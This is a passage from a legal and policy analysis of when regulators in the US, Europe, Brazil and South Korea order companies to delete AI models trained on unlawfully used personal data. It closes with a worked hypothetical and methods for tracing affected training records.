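The FTC next used the clause in a children's privacy case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which ran a weight-management programme for children called Kurbo. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), WW agreed to pay $1.5 million over alleged violations of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires services to notify parents and obtain their consent before collecting data from children under 13. The FTC explained when it announced the settlement that WW could keep the children's data if it obtained parents' consent afterwards. As in Everalbum, the models had to be deleted even if consent was later obtained.

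In 2023 and 2024 the FTC used versions of the remedy against the online learning platform Edmodo, Amazon's doorbell-camera company Ring, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the antivirus company Avast. Amazon settled a case over its Alexa voice assistant in the same period. The table compares these cases and the 2026 OkCupid settlement.

| Case | Alleged conduct | Changed or broken promise? | What had to go |
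|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Took Facebook data through a survey app | Broken: users were told it would not identify them | The data, and algorithms originating in it wholly or partly |
| Everalbum (2021) | Applied face recognition by default and kept deactivated users' photos | Broken | Those photos, embeddings without consent, and all models built wholly or partly with users' images |
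| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data without proper notice or parental consent | No | The data, unless parents agreed later, and all models built wholly or partly with it |
| Edmodo (2023) | Collected pupils' data without valid consent | No | Models built with data that neither parents nor schools had authorised |
| Amazon Alexa (2023) | Kept children's voice data, and some data that users had asked it to delete | Broken | Inactive child accounts and some recordings and location data, but no existing models |
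| Ring (2023) | Let staff watch private videos and trained algorithms on videos without consent | Partly: the FTC also alleged false security claims | Older videos and face embeddings, and work derived from them |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Used error-prone face recognition to flag suspected shoplifters | No, though it had breached an earlier FTC order | The images, and algorithms built with them |
| Avast (2024) | Sold browsing data collected by privacy software | Broken | Browsing data passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and algorithms Jumpshot derived from it |
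| OkCupid (2026) | Gave users' photos to Clarifai | Broken | Nothing |

None of these companies had applied new terms to old data. Gateway, Facebook and 1Health had, and the FTC did not make any of them delete a model. A company that retroactively changes its terms to allow AI training could therefore argue that there is no precedent for ordering model deletion over such a change. The FTC could answer that it treats the change as a broken promise, and that it required Everalbum and Avast to delete algorithms after they broke their promises.

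Regulators took a milder approach with Alexa. Amazon did not have to delete its existing voice models, but it could no longer create or improve products using recordings and location data that people had asked it to delete. This keeps the data out of future training but lets the company keep whatever it has already gained from it.

The deletion deadlines were short. Cambridge Analytica had ten days, and Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its images and algorithms. WW had 90 days to delete its models, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). WW and Everalbum both had to swear that they had deleted their models. Rite Aid's order went furthest in dealing with copies held elsewhere. The company had to find third parties that had received the images or anything derived from them, tell them to delete the material and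 ask for written confirmation, while Cambridge Analytica only had to name its recipients.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

In 2014, Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, emailed OkCupid's co-founder Maxwell Krohn to ask for data, writing that the dating site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC alleged in its complaint that OkCupid's president and chief technology officer were directly involved in giving Clarifai nearly three million photos, along with users' location and demographic information. Clarifai paid nothing and provided no services in return. OkCupid signed no agreement with Clarifai and placed no limits on its use of the data.

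A 2019 New York Times article made the transfer public. OkCupid's owners prepared a statement for the newspaper denying that they had helped Clarifai, and OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information was false. The FTC opened an investigation and in May 2022 petitioned a court to make OkCupid's parent, Match, hand over documents, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. The FTC won that dispute. The companies signed the settlement on 23 February 2026, and the FTC filed it in a Texas federal court on 30 March after a 2–0 vote.

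The order forbids OkCupid and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share and delete people's information, and what their privacy controls do. It does not require them to pay or delete anything. The FTC had no power to fine them and, as Reuters notes, did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Still, the FTC could have made OkCupid ask Clarifai in writing to delete the photos and report the answer, as it required Rite Aid to do with those who received its data.

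The ban lasts 20 years from the day the court enters the order. The FTC's announcement called the ban permanent, and the order does "permanently" restrain the companies, but the order itself expires after those 20 years. The Next Web reported the 20-year term. MediaPost's *OKCupid Gave User Photos To Facial Recognition Company, FTC Charges* mentioned ten years of compliance reports, which reflects the order's ten-year duties to report changes and create records.

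Clarifai deleted the photos without an order. The certificate it sent the FTC in April covered the data. It separately told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, that it had deleted the models and that no third party had received the data from it. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Unlike Everalbum, which had to swear to the FTC that its models were gone and faced penalties if it broke its order, Clarifai made its statement about the models without an oath or the threat of such penalties.

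Trahan called the deletion "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should not have settled for less. An FTC spokesman dismissed the criticism as an issue "manufactured by Democrats". The photos were deleted, so the criticism applies most strongly to the models, which Clarifai could have used and sold for more than eleven years.

On the day of the settlement, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that he also said all options remained available but "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". They note that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion either.

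Meador's test is reasonable, but it doesn't obviously favour leaving deletion out. In the OkCupid case, the remaining problem was the photos and models at Clarifai, and a ban on future misstatements by OkCupid did nothing about them. Republicans have used deletion too. The FTC issued the Cambridge Analytica order and proposed the Everalbum one under a Republican chairman, Joseph Simons.

### Where the FTC gets the power

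The FTC can issue an order itself under Section 5(b) of the FTC Act, as it did against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum. The statute lets it order a company to cease and desist from an unlawful practice and does not mention deletion. Phillips relied on a 1965 Supreme Court case about Colgate-Palmolive, which allows the FTC to write orders "broadly enough to prevent respondents from engaging in similarly illegal practices". The courts also require a reasonable relation between the remedy and the violation. That relation is easy to see when a company obtained data by deception and still uses a model built from it. It would be weaker if the deception concerned something else and the model was built from only a few of the affected records.

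The FTC can also ask a federal court for a permanent injunction under Section 13(b), as it did with OkCupid. The Supreme Court narrowed that power in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* on 22 April 2021, two weeks before the Everalbum order became final. The agency had won about $1.3 billion from a payday lender, Scott Tucker, and his companies, but the justices ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorise courts to award monetary relief such as restitution or disgorgement. They reasoned that injunctions address future conduct, while repayment corrects past conduct.

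*AMG* does not forbid model deletion, since deleting a model transfers no money and stops a company from using it in future. But deletion is usually defended as a way to make a wrongdoer give up past gains, and a company could argue that this makes it the kind of retrospective relief the Court ruled out. The FTC would be safer arguing that each day a company uses the model continues the original violation, an argument that the word "disgorgement" does not support.

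Section 13(b) also applies only when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, a limit that matters for old data. OkCupid transferred its photos in 2014. The FTC could point to the later denials, but the fact that the transfer was twelve years old probably weakened the agency's position in the negotiations.

The FTC has stronger legal authority under COPPA, because a company that breaks the COPPA rule faces civil penalties even for a first offence. Section 19 of the FTC Act also lets courts order redress for violations of FTC rules, and for dishonest or fraudulent conduct after the FTC has issued a final order. Its listed remedies include refunds and the "return of property". It is unclear whether a judge would treat a model as something to return, or order its deletion under that remedy.

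None of the companies in the table tested these arguments. Cambridge Analytica defaulted and the rest settled. Everalbum gave up its right to judicial review in its settlement. A company can agree to more than a court could impose, so a clause that recurs in settlements does not prove that a judge would order the same thing.

### Whether deletion is proportionate

In his statement, Chopra wrote that the Everalbum order requires the company "to forfeit the fruits of its deception" and called it an important course correction. In 2019 the commissioners had voted 3–2 for settlements that let Google and YouTube keep algorithms improved with illegally obtained children's data, and let Facebook keep its facial recognition technology. Chopra regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty, which he blamed on the FTC's failure to turn its privacy precedents into a formal rule.

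Deletion matters more as a deterrent when there are no ordinary fines, because breaking a privacy promise then costs a company that keeps its model little more than legal fees. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* treats the requirement to delete models as a significant advance on deleting photos alone. Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told The Register that if a company builds a facial recognition algorithm illegally, "the remedy is to delete the system".

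The legal scholar Tiffany Li coined the term "algorithmic shadow" in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022) for the imprint that data leaves on a model after the data is deleted. Because of this imprint, an order to delete only the data leaves the company with most of what it gained. Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters argue in *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (2022) that agencies should use model deletion more widely.

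The main objection to deletion orders is that the company's loss does not depend on how serious its wrongdoing was. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), accepts that deletion deters misconduct and can stop continuing harm. But he objects that the usual clause requires a company to delete a model trained on any illicit data, however little that data contributed. He proposes that courts and agencies weigh the factors judges traditionally apply to injunctions, including the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and whether a narrower remedy would work.

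His proposal seems right for large general-purpose models and less necessary for the cases the FTC has brought. Everalbum used its customers' faces to build face recognition, so the data and the product were closely connected. The same is true of Cambridge Analytica's personality scores. A chatbot trained on trillions of tokens is different, because a regulator could order the whole model deleted over a few thousand wrongly used messages that made no noticeable difference to its quality.

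Deleting such a chatbot would also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Paravision's customers worked in security and air travel and could switch to another supplier, but a popular AI system may have millions of users and thousands of businesses that depend on it. An agency could reduce this harm by giving the company time to build a replacement, but this would let the company profit from the old model for longer. The FTC's 90-day deadlines suit small models better than large ones.

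Li warned that deletion orders could hurt small companies most and discourage new ones from entering the market. LexBlog notes that deletion could do lasting, possibly irrecoverable harm to companies whose value depends on their technology. A startup may have only one model, while a large company can move customers to another and pay for retraining.

The FTC's record gives this worry some support. Google, YouTube and Facebook kept their algorithms in 2019, and Amazon kept its Alexa models in 2023, while Everalbum and Edmodo had to delete theirs. Ring is an exception because Amazon owns it. But Paravision recovered within a year, and Edmodo had already closed its service before its settlement, so neither is an example of a deletion order putting a healthy small company out of business. Exempting small companies would also create a loophole, since a large company could buy their models afterwards.

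### The messaging app under an Everalbum clause

Suppose the FTC settled with the invented messaging company on Everalbum's terms and defined affected work product as any model developed "in whole or in part" with messages from the 8 million people who joined under the old promise. The company would have to delete Model A, even though those messages make up only 0.2% of its training data. It would have to do so even if the definition covered only the 400,000 objectors, because the model was still developed in part with their messages, which make up 0.01% of the data.

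| | Everalbum wording | Cambridge Analytica wording |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained on the messages | Covered | Covered |
| Model B, fine-tuned from A | Very probably covered | Covered |
| Model C, trained on A's outputs | Arguable | Probably covered |
| Copies of the models that customers hold | Probably not covered | Not covered, but the company must name the recipients |

The Cambridge Analytica order extends further because it requires the deletion of anything that "originated" in the data, even partly, and Model C's training text was generated by a model trained on the messages. A regulator that wants Model C deleted should name derived models in the order, and a company that wants to keep Model C should ask for a definition that excludes it.

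Asking contributors for permission at this stage would help only with the archive. If 2 million of the contributors agreed within the 90 days, the company could keep their messages for later training but would still lose Model A. It would do better to ask before the next training run than to spend the 90 days trying to save Model A.

The two sides disagree about whether deletion is proportionate, and each can point to these numbers. By share of tokens, the objectors' messages account for $4,000 of the $40 million spent on computing for Model A, so deletion would cost the company 10,000 times that amount. But a company that risked losing only $4,000 would have no financial reason to honour anyone's objection. The $40 million comes to $100 per objector, which is not an excessive price for ignoring an explicit refusal.

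Under Wilf-Townsend's factors, the company's treatment of the objectors counts heavily against it, because it gave them a choice and then ignored their answers. Its position on the 7.6 million silent users is better, at least if it sent the email. The FTC might reasonably offer a narrower remedy, such as a longer deadline to replace Model A with a model trained without the messages, and a ban on building anything new from Model A in the meantime. Under the present commissioners, the company could more realistically expect a ban on future misstatements, like the one in the OkCupid case, and no order to delete anything.

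## What regulators in Europe and elsewhere have ordered

The GDPR expressly lets European data protection authorities order a company to erase personal data, whereas the FTC has to argue that its general power to stop unlawful practices includes a power to order deletion. Yet the European authorities have mostly responded to AI training with pauses, negotiated promises and one large fine, which a court has since annulled. Among the main cases outside the United States, only a South Korean one ended with an order to destroy a model.

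### What the GDPR allows

Under Article 58(2) GDPR, a data protection authority can warn or reprimand a company, order it to change its processing by a set date, restrict or ban the processing, order it to erase personal data, and fine it. For a breach of the GDPR's basic principles, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the FTC, an authority can impose that fine for a first offence.

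Article 17 of the GDPR lets people themselves demand that a company erase their data. They can do this, for example, if they have withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data, if they have objected and the company has no overriding reason to continue, or if the company processed the data unlawfully. The company can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim. If it erases the data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

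Most people whose old messages end up in a training set will never ask to have them erased. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about a Hungarian municipality, that a data protection authority can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if nobody has requested it.

Neither article mentions AI models. The power to order erasure covers personal data, so it extends to a model only if the model contains some. Otherwise, an authority that wanted the model removed would have to ban the processing or order the company to comply in some other way. The company could then argue that running a model that contains no personal data isn't processing personal data.

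### Measures against an unlawfully trained model

Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, an authority can fine a company that trained a model without a legal basis, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If erasing only that part is not possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if this is proportionate. The EDPB suggests weighing the risks to people, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. Authorities may also consider whether the company could remedy the infringement another way, such as by retraining the model.

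Read literally, this would let a company keep its model whenever it could separate the unlawful records from the rest of its dataset. That would make the remedy nearly pointless once training had finished. The reference to retraining suggests that the EDPB also wanted authorities to deal with what remains of those records in the model, but the opinion could have been clearer.

The approach resembles Wilf-Townsend's proposal for American courts and is much more lenient than the Everalbum order. One weakness is that retraining a model is less feasible the more it cost to train, so the largest developers have the best argument for keeping theirs. An authority could respond by allowing more time to retrain.

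National law can be stricter. The EDPB points to a provision of Italy's data protection code that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules.

### What it means for a company that buys a model

The consequences of unlawful training depend on who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB describes three scenarios.

In one scenario, the company that trained the model also runs it, and the model still contains personal data. The unlawful training does not automatically make running the model unlawful. The authority has to decide whether the two activities serve separate purposes and how far the first affects the second. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test. An order to delete the data would also stop the company from processing it later. Businesses that use the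 model through the developer's online service could then lose access at short notice, so they should negotiate a right to early warning and a replacement model.

A business that buys or downloads the weights and runs them itself becomes responsible for any personal data they contain. The EDPB expects it to check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, by looking at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. It expects a closer look if running the model carries greater risks. The business may learn little about the data because many developers don't publish their sources. It often won't find an infringement ruling either, because authorities that accept a pause or an undertaking usually don't issue one.

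The developer can give the buyer some help. A developer that has to erase personal data may also have to notify the buyer under Article 19 of the GDPR. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that the systems comply with data protection law, but the EDPB warns that such a declaration may not be conclusive. Built-in filters that the buyer cannot bypass help in the balancing test, but a buyer who downloads the weights does not get filters that run on the developer's servers.

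The remaining scenario, in which the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it, is the safest for a buyer. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect later use. The GDPR still covers any personal data that people type into the model. A developer's claim that the model is anonymous is not enough, so a buyer should ask for the results of tests that tried to extract training data. If someone later finds a way to extract that data, the buyer is again responsible for personal data in the weights.

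A company can train a model unlawfully, remove the personal data and keep the commercial benefit, which critics could fairly call a loophole. The EDPB says authorities can still act against the original training. They could fine the company for it, but they would find it difficult to order the erasure of an anonymous model under a power that covers only personal data.

### Whether a model contains personal data

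A person can demand erasure from a model only if it contains their data, and European authorities have disagreed about whether models ever contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that large language models do not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and records mathematical relationships between them, and in the authority's view neither a token nor a weight is information about a particular person. The authority considered attacks that extract training text generally too laborious to change this conclusion.

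In Hamburg's view, people cannot demand that a company erase anything from the model itself. They can exercise their rights over the training files, the text users enter and the answers the system produces. The company must still train lawfully, but even if it doesn't, another company can lawfully run the model.

The EDPB rejected this as a general rule five months later. It reasoned that a model may have "absorbed" personal data in its parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded so that only a machine can read it. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate that person. For others, the developer has to show that the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from the model by reasonable means is insignificant, as is the likelihood that its answers relate to the people in the training data.

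The EDPB has the stronger argument on encoding. Compressing a customer list does not make it anonymous, even though the compressed file contains no readable names. Hamburg could reply that a compressed file returns the whole list, whereas a language model returns only fragments of its training data. This difference is a good reason to reject the opposite rule, which would treat every model trained on personal data as storing that data. A model may be able to reproduce a phone number that appeared on hundreds of web pages, yet retain nothing recoverable from a message that appeared once in its training data.

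Under the case-by-case test, the right to erasure from a model depends on evidence that individuals rarely have, because they cannot inspect the weights and would have to find a prompt that produces their data. The EDPB suggests that a company let people report such outputs and how to reproduce them, so that the company can test ways of removing the data. It lists this as a voluntary safeguard that would help a company in the balancing test.

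### Five cases

The cases below differ in what people had agreed to. Meta in Brazil and X in Ireland come closest to retroactive consent, because both companies had recently changed their policies.

| Case | What people had given their data for | What the authority did | Did a model have to go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter Lab, South Korea (2021) | Analysis of their chats and "New Service Development" | Fined the company and ordered corrections | No known order, though the company said it would discard the model |
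| OpenAI, Italy (2023–24) | Mostly text published online for other readers | Banned ChatGPT's processing temporarily, then imposed a fine, which a court annulled | No |
| Meta, Brazil (2024) | Use of Meta's services under an older privacy policy | Suspended the new policy on AI training for about two months | No |
| X, Ireland (2024) | Public posts on a social network | Went to court, where X agreed to stop | No |
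| Alipay, South Korea (2025) | Identity checks and payments through Kakao Pay | Fined Kakao Pay and Apple | Yes, Alipay's scoring model |

### Brazil's suspension of Meta's policy

On 2 July 2024, within days of Meta's new privacy policy taking effect, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the part that allowed training generative AI on personal data. It also told Meta to stop such training in all its products, including on the data of people who did not use them, according to Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024), a law firm's summary. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* (2024) lists a penalty of 50,000 reais a day for disobeying.

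The consumer group IDEC had asked the ANPD to intervene. According to an analysis in the legal publication Migalhas, the main concerns were Meta's lack of transparency and the difficulty of exercising the right to object under Brazilian law. Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, but on 10 July the agency upheld the suspension and gave Meta more time to prove that it had complied.

The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after approving a plan in which Meta promised to notify Facebook and Instagram users, explain the training more precisely and tell people about their right to object. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan* (2024) lists these commitments. Meta began sending the notices on 3 September, by email and in the apps, and let users refuse, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data*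 (2024).

Brazilian users gained a usable opt-out, but the ANPD did not require Meta to ask for consent to use their old posts. People who missed or ignored the notices were in the same position as the messaging app's silent users.

### Ireland's case against X

In July 2024 X changed its policy on using public posts to train its Grok chatbot, according to Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data*. In August Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied to the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the training. X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August from users in the European Economic Area. In September it made the suspension permanent, and the DPC ended the case. No lead authority had used such powers against AI training before, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement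 in Europe* (2026).

X's undertaking covered its use of the posts. There is no public record of X having to delete or retrain any version of Grok that had already been trained on them. European users still got more protection than Americans, whose posts X uses by default.

On 11 April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced an inquiry into whether X had trained Grok on Europeans' public posts lawfully and transparently. The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* suggested that xAI's purchase of X might have prompted the inquiry. The commission had announced no decision by early December 2026. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry into sexualised images made with Grok, which does not concern consent to training.

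### Italy's decision against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating OpenAI after press reports of a ChatGPT bug on 20 March 2023, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April in return for changes. Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, the Cross-Border Data Forum reports.

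In November 2024 the Garante found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training its models before it started. It also found that OpenAI had failed to inform people, check users' ages, report a March 2023 data breach, or run a public information campaign the Garante had ordered that year. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It did not order OpenAI to delete a model.

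OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante had lacked the authority to make it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base.

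The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The judge held that this distinction had no legal basis. Under a 2019 EDPB opinion, open cases move to the new lead authority, and the judge treated the opinion as authoritative but not binding. In the judge's view, an authority keeps its case only if it has made a final decision before the company's main base changes.

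That point settled the case, so the judge did not consider whether the training had a legal basis. OpenAI avoided the fine without any court approving its training. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga emphasised this after the full reasoning appeared in May. The Garante could have appealed to Italy's highest court, but there was no public sign of an appeal by early December 2026.

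The ruling follows the EDPB's text closely and keeps several authorities from punishing the same conduct. It also lets a company under investigation choose a new regulator by opening an office in another country before the first regulator finishes. When the Cross-Border Data Forum's article appeared in March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

### South Korea's two cases

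The South Korean company Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analysed people's conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk. It used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses, to develop Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* explains that Iruda could also reply with messages from a store of 100 million written by women in their twenties. Deleting that store would remove real people's words, but the separately trained model could still retain some of them.

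The company relied on a "New Service Development" clause in the terms that users accepted when they logged in. In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) held that accepting this clause was not explicit consent, because users could not have anticipated a chatbot from it. The ruling directly addresses the vague purposes that companies put in their terms, and its reasoning would also apply to "improving our services".

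The PIPC found eight violations, imposed 103.3 million won (about $93,000) in penalties and fines, and issued corrective orders, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab had already said in January that it would discard Iruda's database and deep learning model once the investigations ended.

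Users also sued, and in June 2025 a Seoul court awarded them damages. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data and that the training was scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* (2025). Lee's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025) reports that the awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won each ($73 to about $290) and that Scatter Lab appealed. Even the lowest award is thousands of times the one cent per person that the messaging company's lawyers might offer.

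The PIPC went further in January 2025, in a case about a model that scored Apple's customers. Apple wanted to know whether customers would have enough money to cover their App Store purchases, and Alipay, a payments company, built a model that gave each customer a score. According to the PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay, a South Korean payment service, sent Alipay data on its users three times in 2018 to help build the model, then sent users' data every day from June 2019 to May 2024. The daily transfers covered about 40 million people, including Android users who did not need a score for Apple's store.

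The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million) and Apple about 2.4 billion won. It ordered Alipay to destroy the model because it considered the unlawfully provided data the root of the violation. The IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* contrasts this with European authorities' focus on the underlying data. The PIPC did not order model deletion in every case. In April 2025, it ordered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to delete data it had sent abroad and halt unlawful transfers, but not to delete a model.

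Kakao Pay challenged its own sanctions, but in June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court held that users' consent to identification, authentication and billing did not cover sending data to Alipay or calculating the scores (Sung 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). Kakao Pay appealed within weeks (Lee 2026, *KakaoPay takes Alipay data-transfer case to appellate court in South Korea*). Its lawsuit does not test the order against Alipay, so the strongest precedent outside the United States for deleting a model rests on the regulator's decision alone.

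In August 2026, South Korea's parliament passed an amendment that creates a lawful basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest, according to the PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026). That basis would be unlikely to cover a scoring model built for one company's app store.

### Why deletion is rarer outside the United States

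The FTC required the deletion of models or algorithms in seven of the nine American cases compared earlier, while regulators required it in only one of the five cases here. Much of the difference comes from timing. The ANPD and the DPC stepped in within weeks of a policy change, while the FTC usually acted years after a company had built its product. A pause can keep old data out of a model, so there may be nothing to delete.

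European and South Korean authorities can impose fines directly, so they have less need to use deletion as a deterrent, but courts sometimes overturn the fines. In the same week that OpenAI won in Rome, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon over targeted advertising because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

The kind of model also explains part of the pattern. Alipay's and Everalbum's models each did one job, whereas Grok and ChatGPT run on large general-purpose models, for which deletion is hardest to justify. No regulator in these American, European, Brazilian and South Korean cases ordered a company to delete a general-purpose language model.

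A Cross-Border Data Forum article credits the authorities with real changes but objects that negotiated results set no precedent and leave other companies unsure what the law requires. The objection is fair, and the uncertainty also affects people who posted years ago. An undertaking like X's keeps certain posts out of future training but doesn't settle whether past training was lawful, which those people would need to know before demanding erasure from the model.

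### The messaging app before a European authority

Suppose the 8 million people who joined under the old promise live in the EU, and the lead authority finds that the company unlawfully trained Model A on their 20 billion tokens. The messages came from the company's own archive, so it can identify them in its training files, and the authority would probably order it to erase them there first. What happens to the models depends on whose view of them is right.

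| | EDPB's test | Hamburg's view |
|---|---|---|
| Training files | Erase the messages | Erase the messages |
| Model A | Retraining or deletion is possible if it can reveal people's messages | No erasure from the weights, only from the files and outputs |
| Model B, run by a customer | The customer must check how A and B were trained | The customer may run it but must handle inputs and outputs lawfully |
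| Model C | Outside the GDPR if tests show that it reveals no personal data | Outside the GDPR, apart from inputs and outputs |

The outcome for Model C is more favorable here than under the Cambridge Analytica wording, which would probably have covered it. Model B's customer is worse off than Everalbum's customers were, because once the authority has published its finding, the customer cannot claim it had no reason to suspect unlawful training.

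Whether an order to replace Model A would be proportionate depends mostly on what can be extracted from it. If it can repeat private conversations, an order to retrain it would be hard to call excessive, especially as the company ignored 400,000 objections. If careful tests extract nothing, a fine and a ban on using the messages in later models would be more likely.

The company would have fared better if the authority had intervened in March 2025, before training began. A suspension like Brazil's would have delayed it by a few months and required it to give a clearer notice.

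## Tracing which data and which models are affected

A company that has to remove people's data first needs a list of the affected records and models. Under the law, the hypothetical messaging company's total could be either 1 billion or 20 billion tokens, but nobody has yet found those tokens in Model A's training files.

### The order of work

The company should first freeze the data, which means keeping the old messages but no longer using them. Its engineers stop every training run that reads the messages, keep the archive out of new datasets and make no more models from A, B or C. Otherwise the list of affected models will grow while staff are compiling it. Under Article 18 GDPR, a person who has objected can demand a similar freeze while the company checks whether its reasons for using the data override the person's.

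The company next has to establish which terms applied when each person wrote each message. For this it needs the time of each message and a dated history of the terms its author accepted, the notices they received and the choices they made. A sign-up date isn't enough, because someone who joined in 2019 may have written half their messages after the new notice. If the company's database overwrites the old entry whenever a user accepts new terms, the earlier history is lost. A group chat can fall under several sets of terms, since each member has a different history.

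Engineers then look for those messages in the training corpus, the files the model trained on. These can differ a good deal from the archive, because filters drop some messages and edit others. Finally, the company lists every model made from the corpus. The list should include fine-tunes, distilled models and the intermediate copies that engineers save during training, as well as any text that the models generated for later training.

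### Where the trail breaks

A company usually loses the link between a message and its author before training starts. Engineers merge the messages with web pages, books and code, and the merged files may keep only a label such as "messages" for each record. If the company strips names and account numbers from the text as a privacy safeguard, as the EDPB suggests, it also removes the information it would need to honour an objection. It can avoid this by giving each author a code and storing the table that links codes to accounts separately, with restricted access.

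Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, can also make an objector's data hard to trace. If the objector's message was forwarded to fifty chats, the engineers may have kept one copy and recorded only its sender, who may never have objected. A search under the objector's account would then miss the copy in the corpus.

Tokenisation turns the text into numbers, and packing joins short documents to fill training sequences of a fixed length. Suppose the average message has 20 tokens, each sequence holds 8,000 tokens, and the engineers shuffled the messages in among the other text. The objectors' 1 billion tokens are then 50 million messages, nearly all in different sequences. If the company can tell only which sequences contain an objector's message, it has to throw out about 400 billion tokens, or 4% of the corpus, to remove the objectors' 0.01%.

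Copies outside the company are harder still to trace. Contractors who label data, cloud backup services and research partners may hold some of the messages, but the company's index covers only its own files. OkCupid gave Clarifai its photos without any agreement, so it had no contract to rely on if it wanted them back.

An index by author also misses quotations. If another user pasted an objector's words into a chat, the index lists that message under the user who pasted it. Engineers can search for exact copies, but they have to set a minimum length, because a search for "happy birthday" would match messages from millions of unrelated users. The search will also miss paraphrases. The company should disclose these gaps when it reports what it has removed, since the quoted words may be as private as the original.

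### Tracking records as the corpus is built

Many of these breaks are avoidable if engineers record each author while they prepare the data. Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, describes a tool for doing this, with public code. It keeps three linked tables:

- The authors table holds each person's name, email address and a mark that shows whether they have withdrawn.
- The sections table holds each source file, with its licence, year and authors.
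- The document index has an entry for every training record, with a fingerprint of the text (a code computed from it, which changes if the text changes) and links to the sections it came from.

An engineer adds one instruction to the existing program at the point where it writes each record. When a contributor asks to withdraw, an operator changes only the mark on that person's entry. The next query follows the links from the contributor to the sections and then to the records, and returns a list of files and fingerprints. That list is the forget set, the training records whose influence the company has to remove. The operator can undo the withdrawal by changing the mark back.

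A separate index handles packing by storing the number of tokens in each document, in order, so the tool can work out positions by adding up the counts. If the first two documents have 300 and 500 tokens, the third starts at token 801. With this index, the messaging company could skip an objector's 20 tokens and keep the other 7,980 in the sequence.

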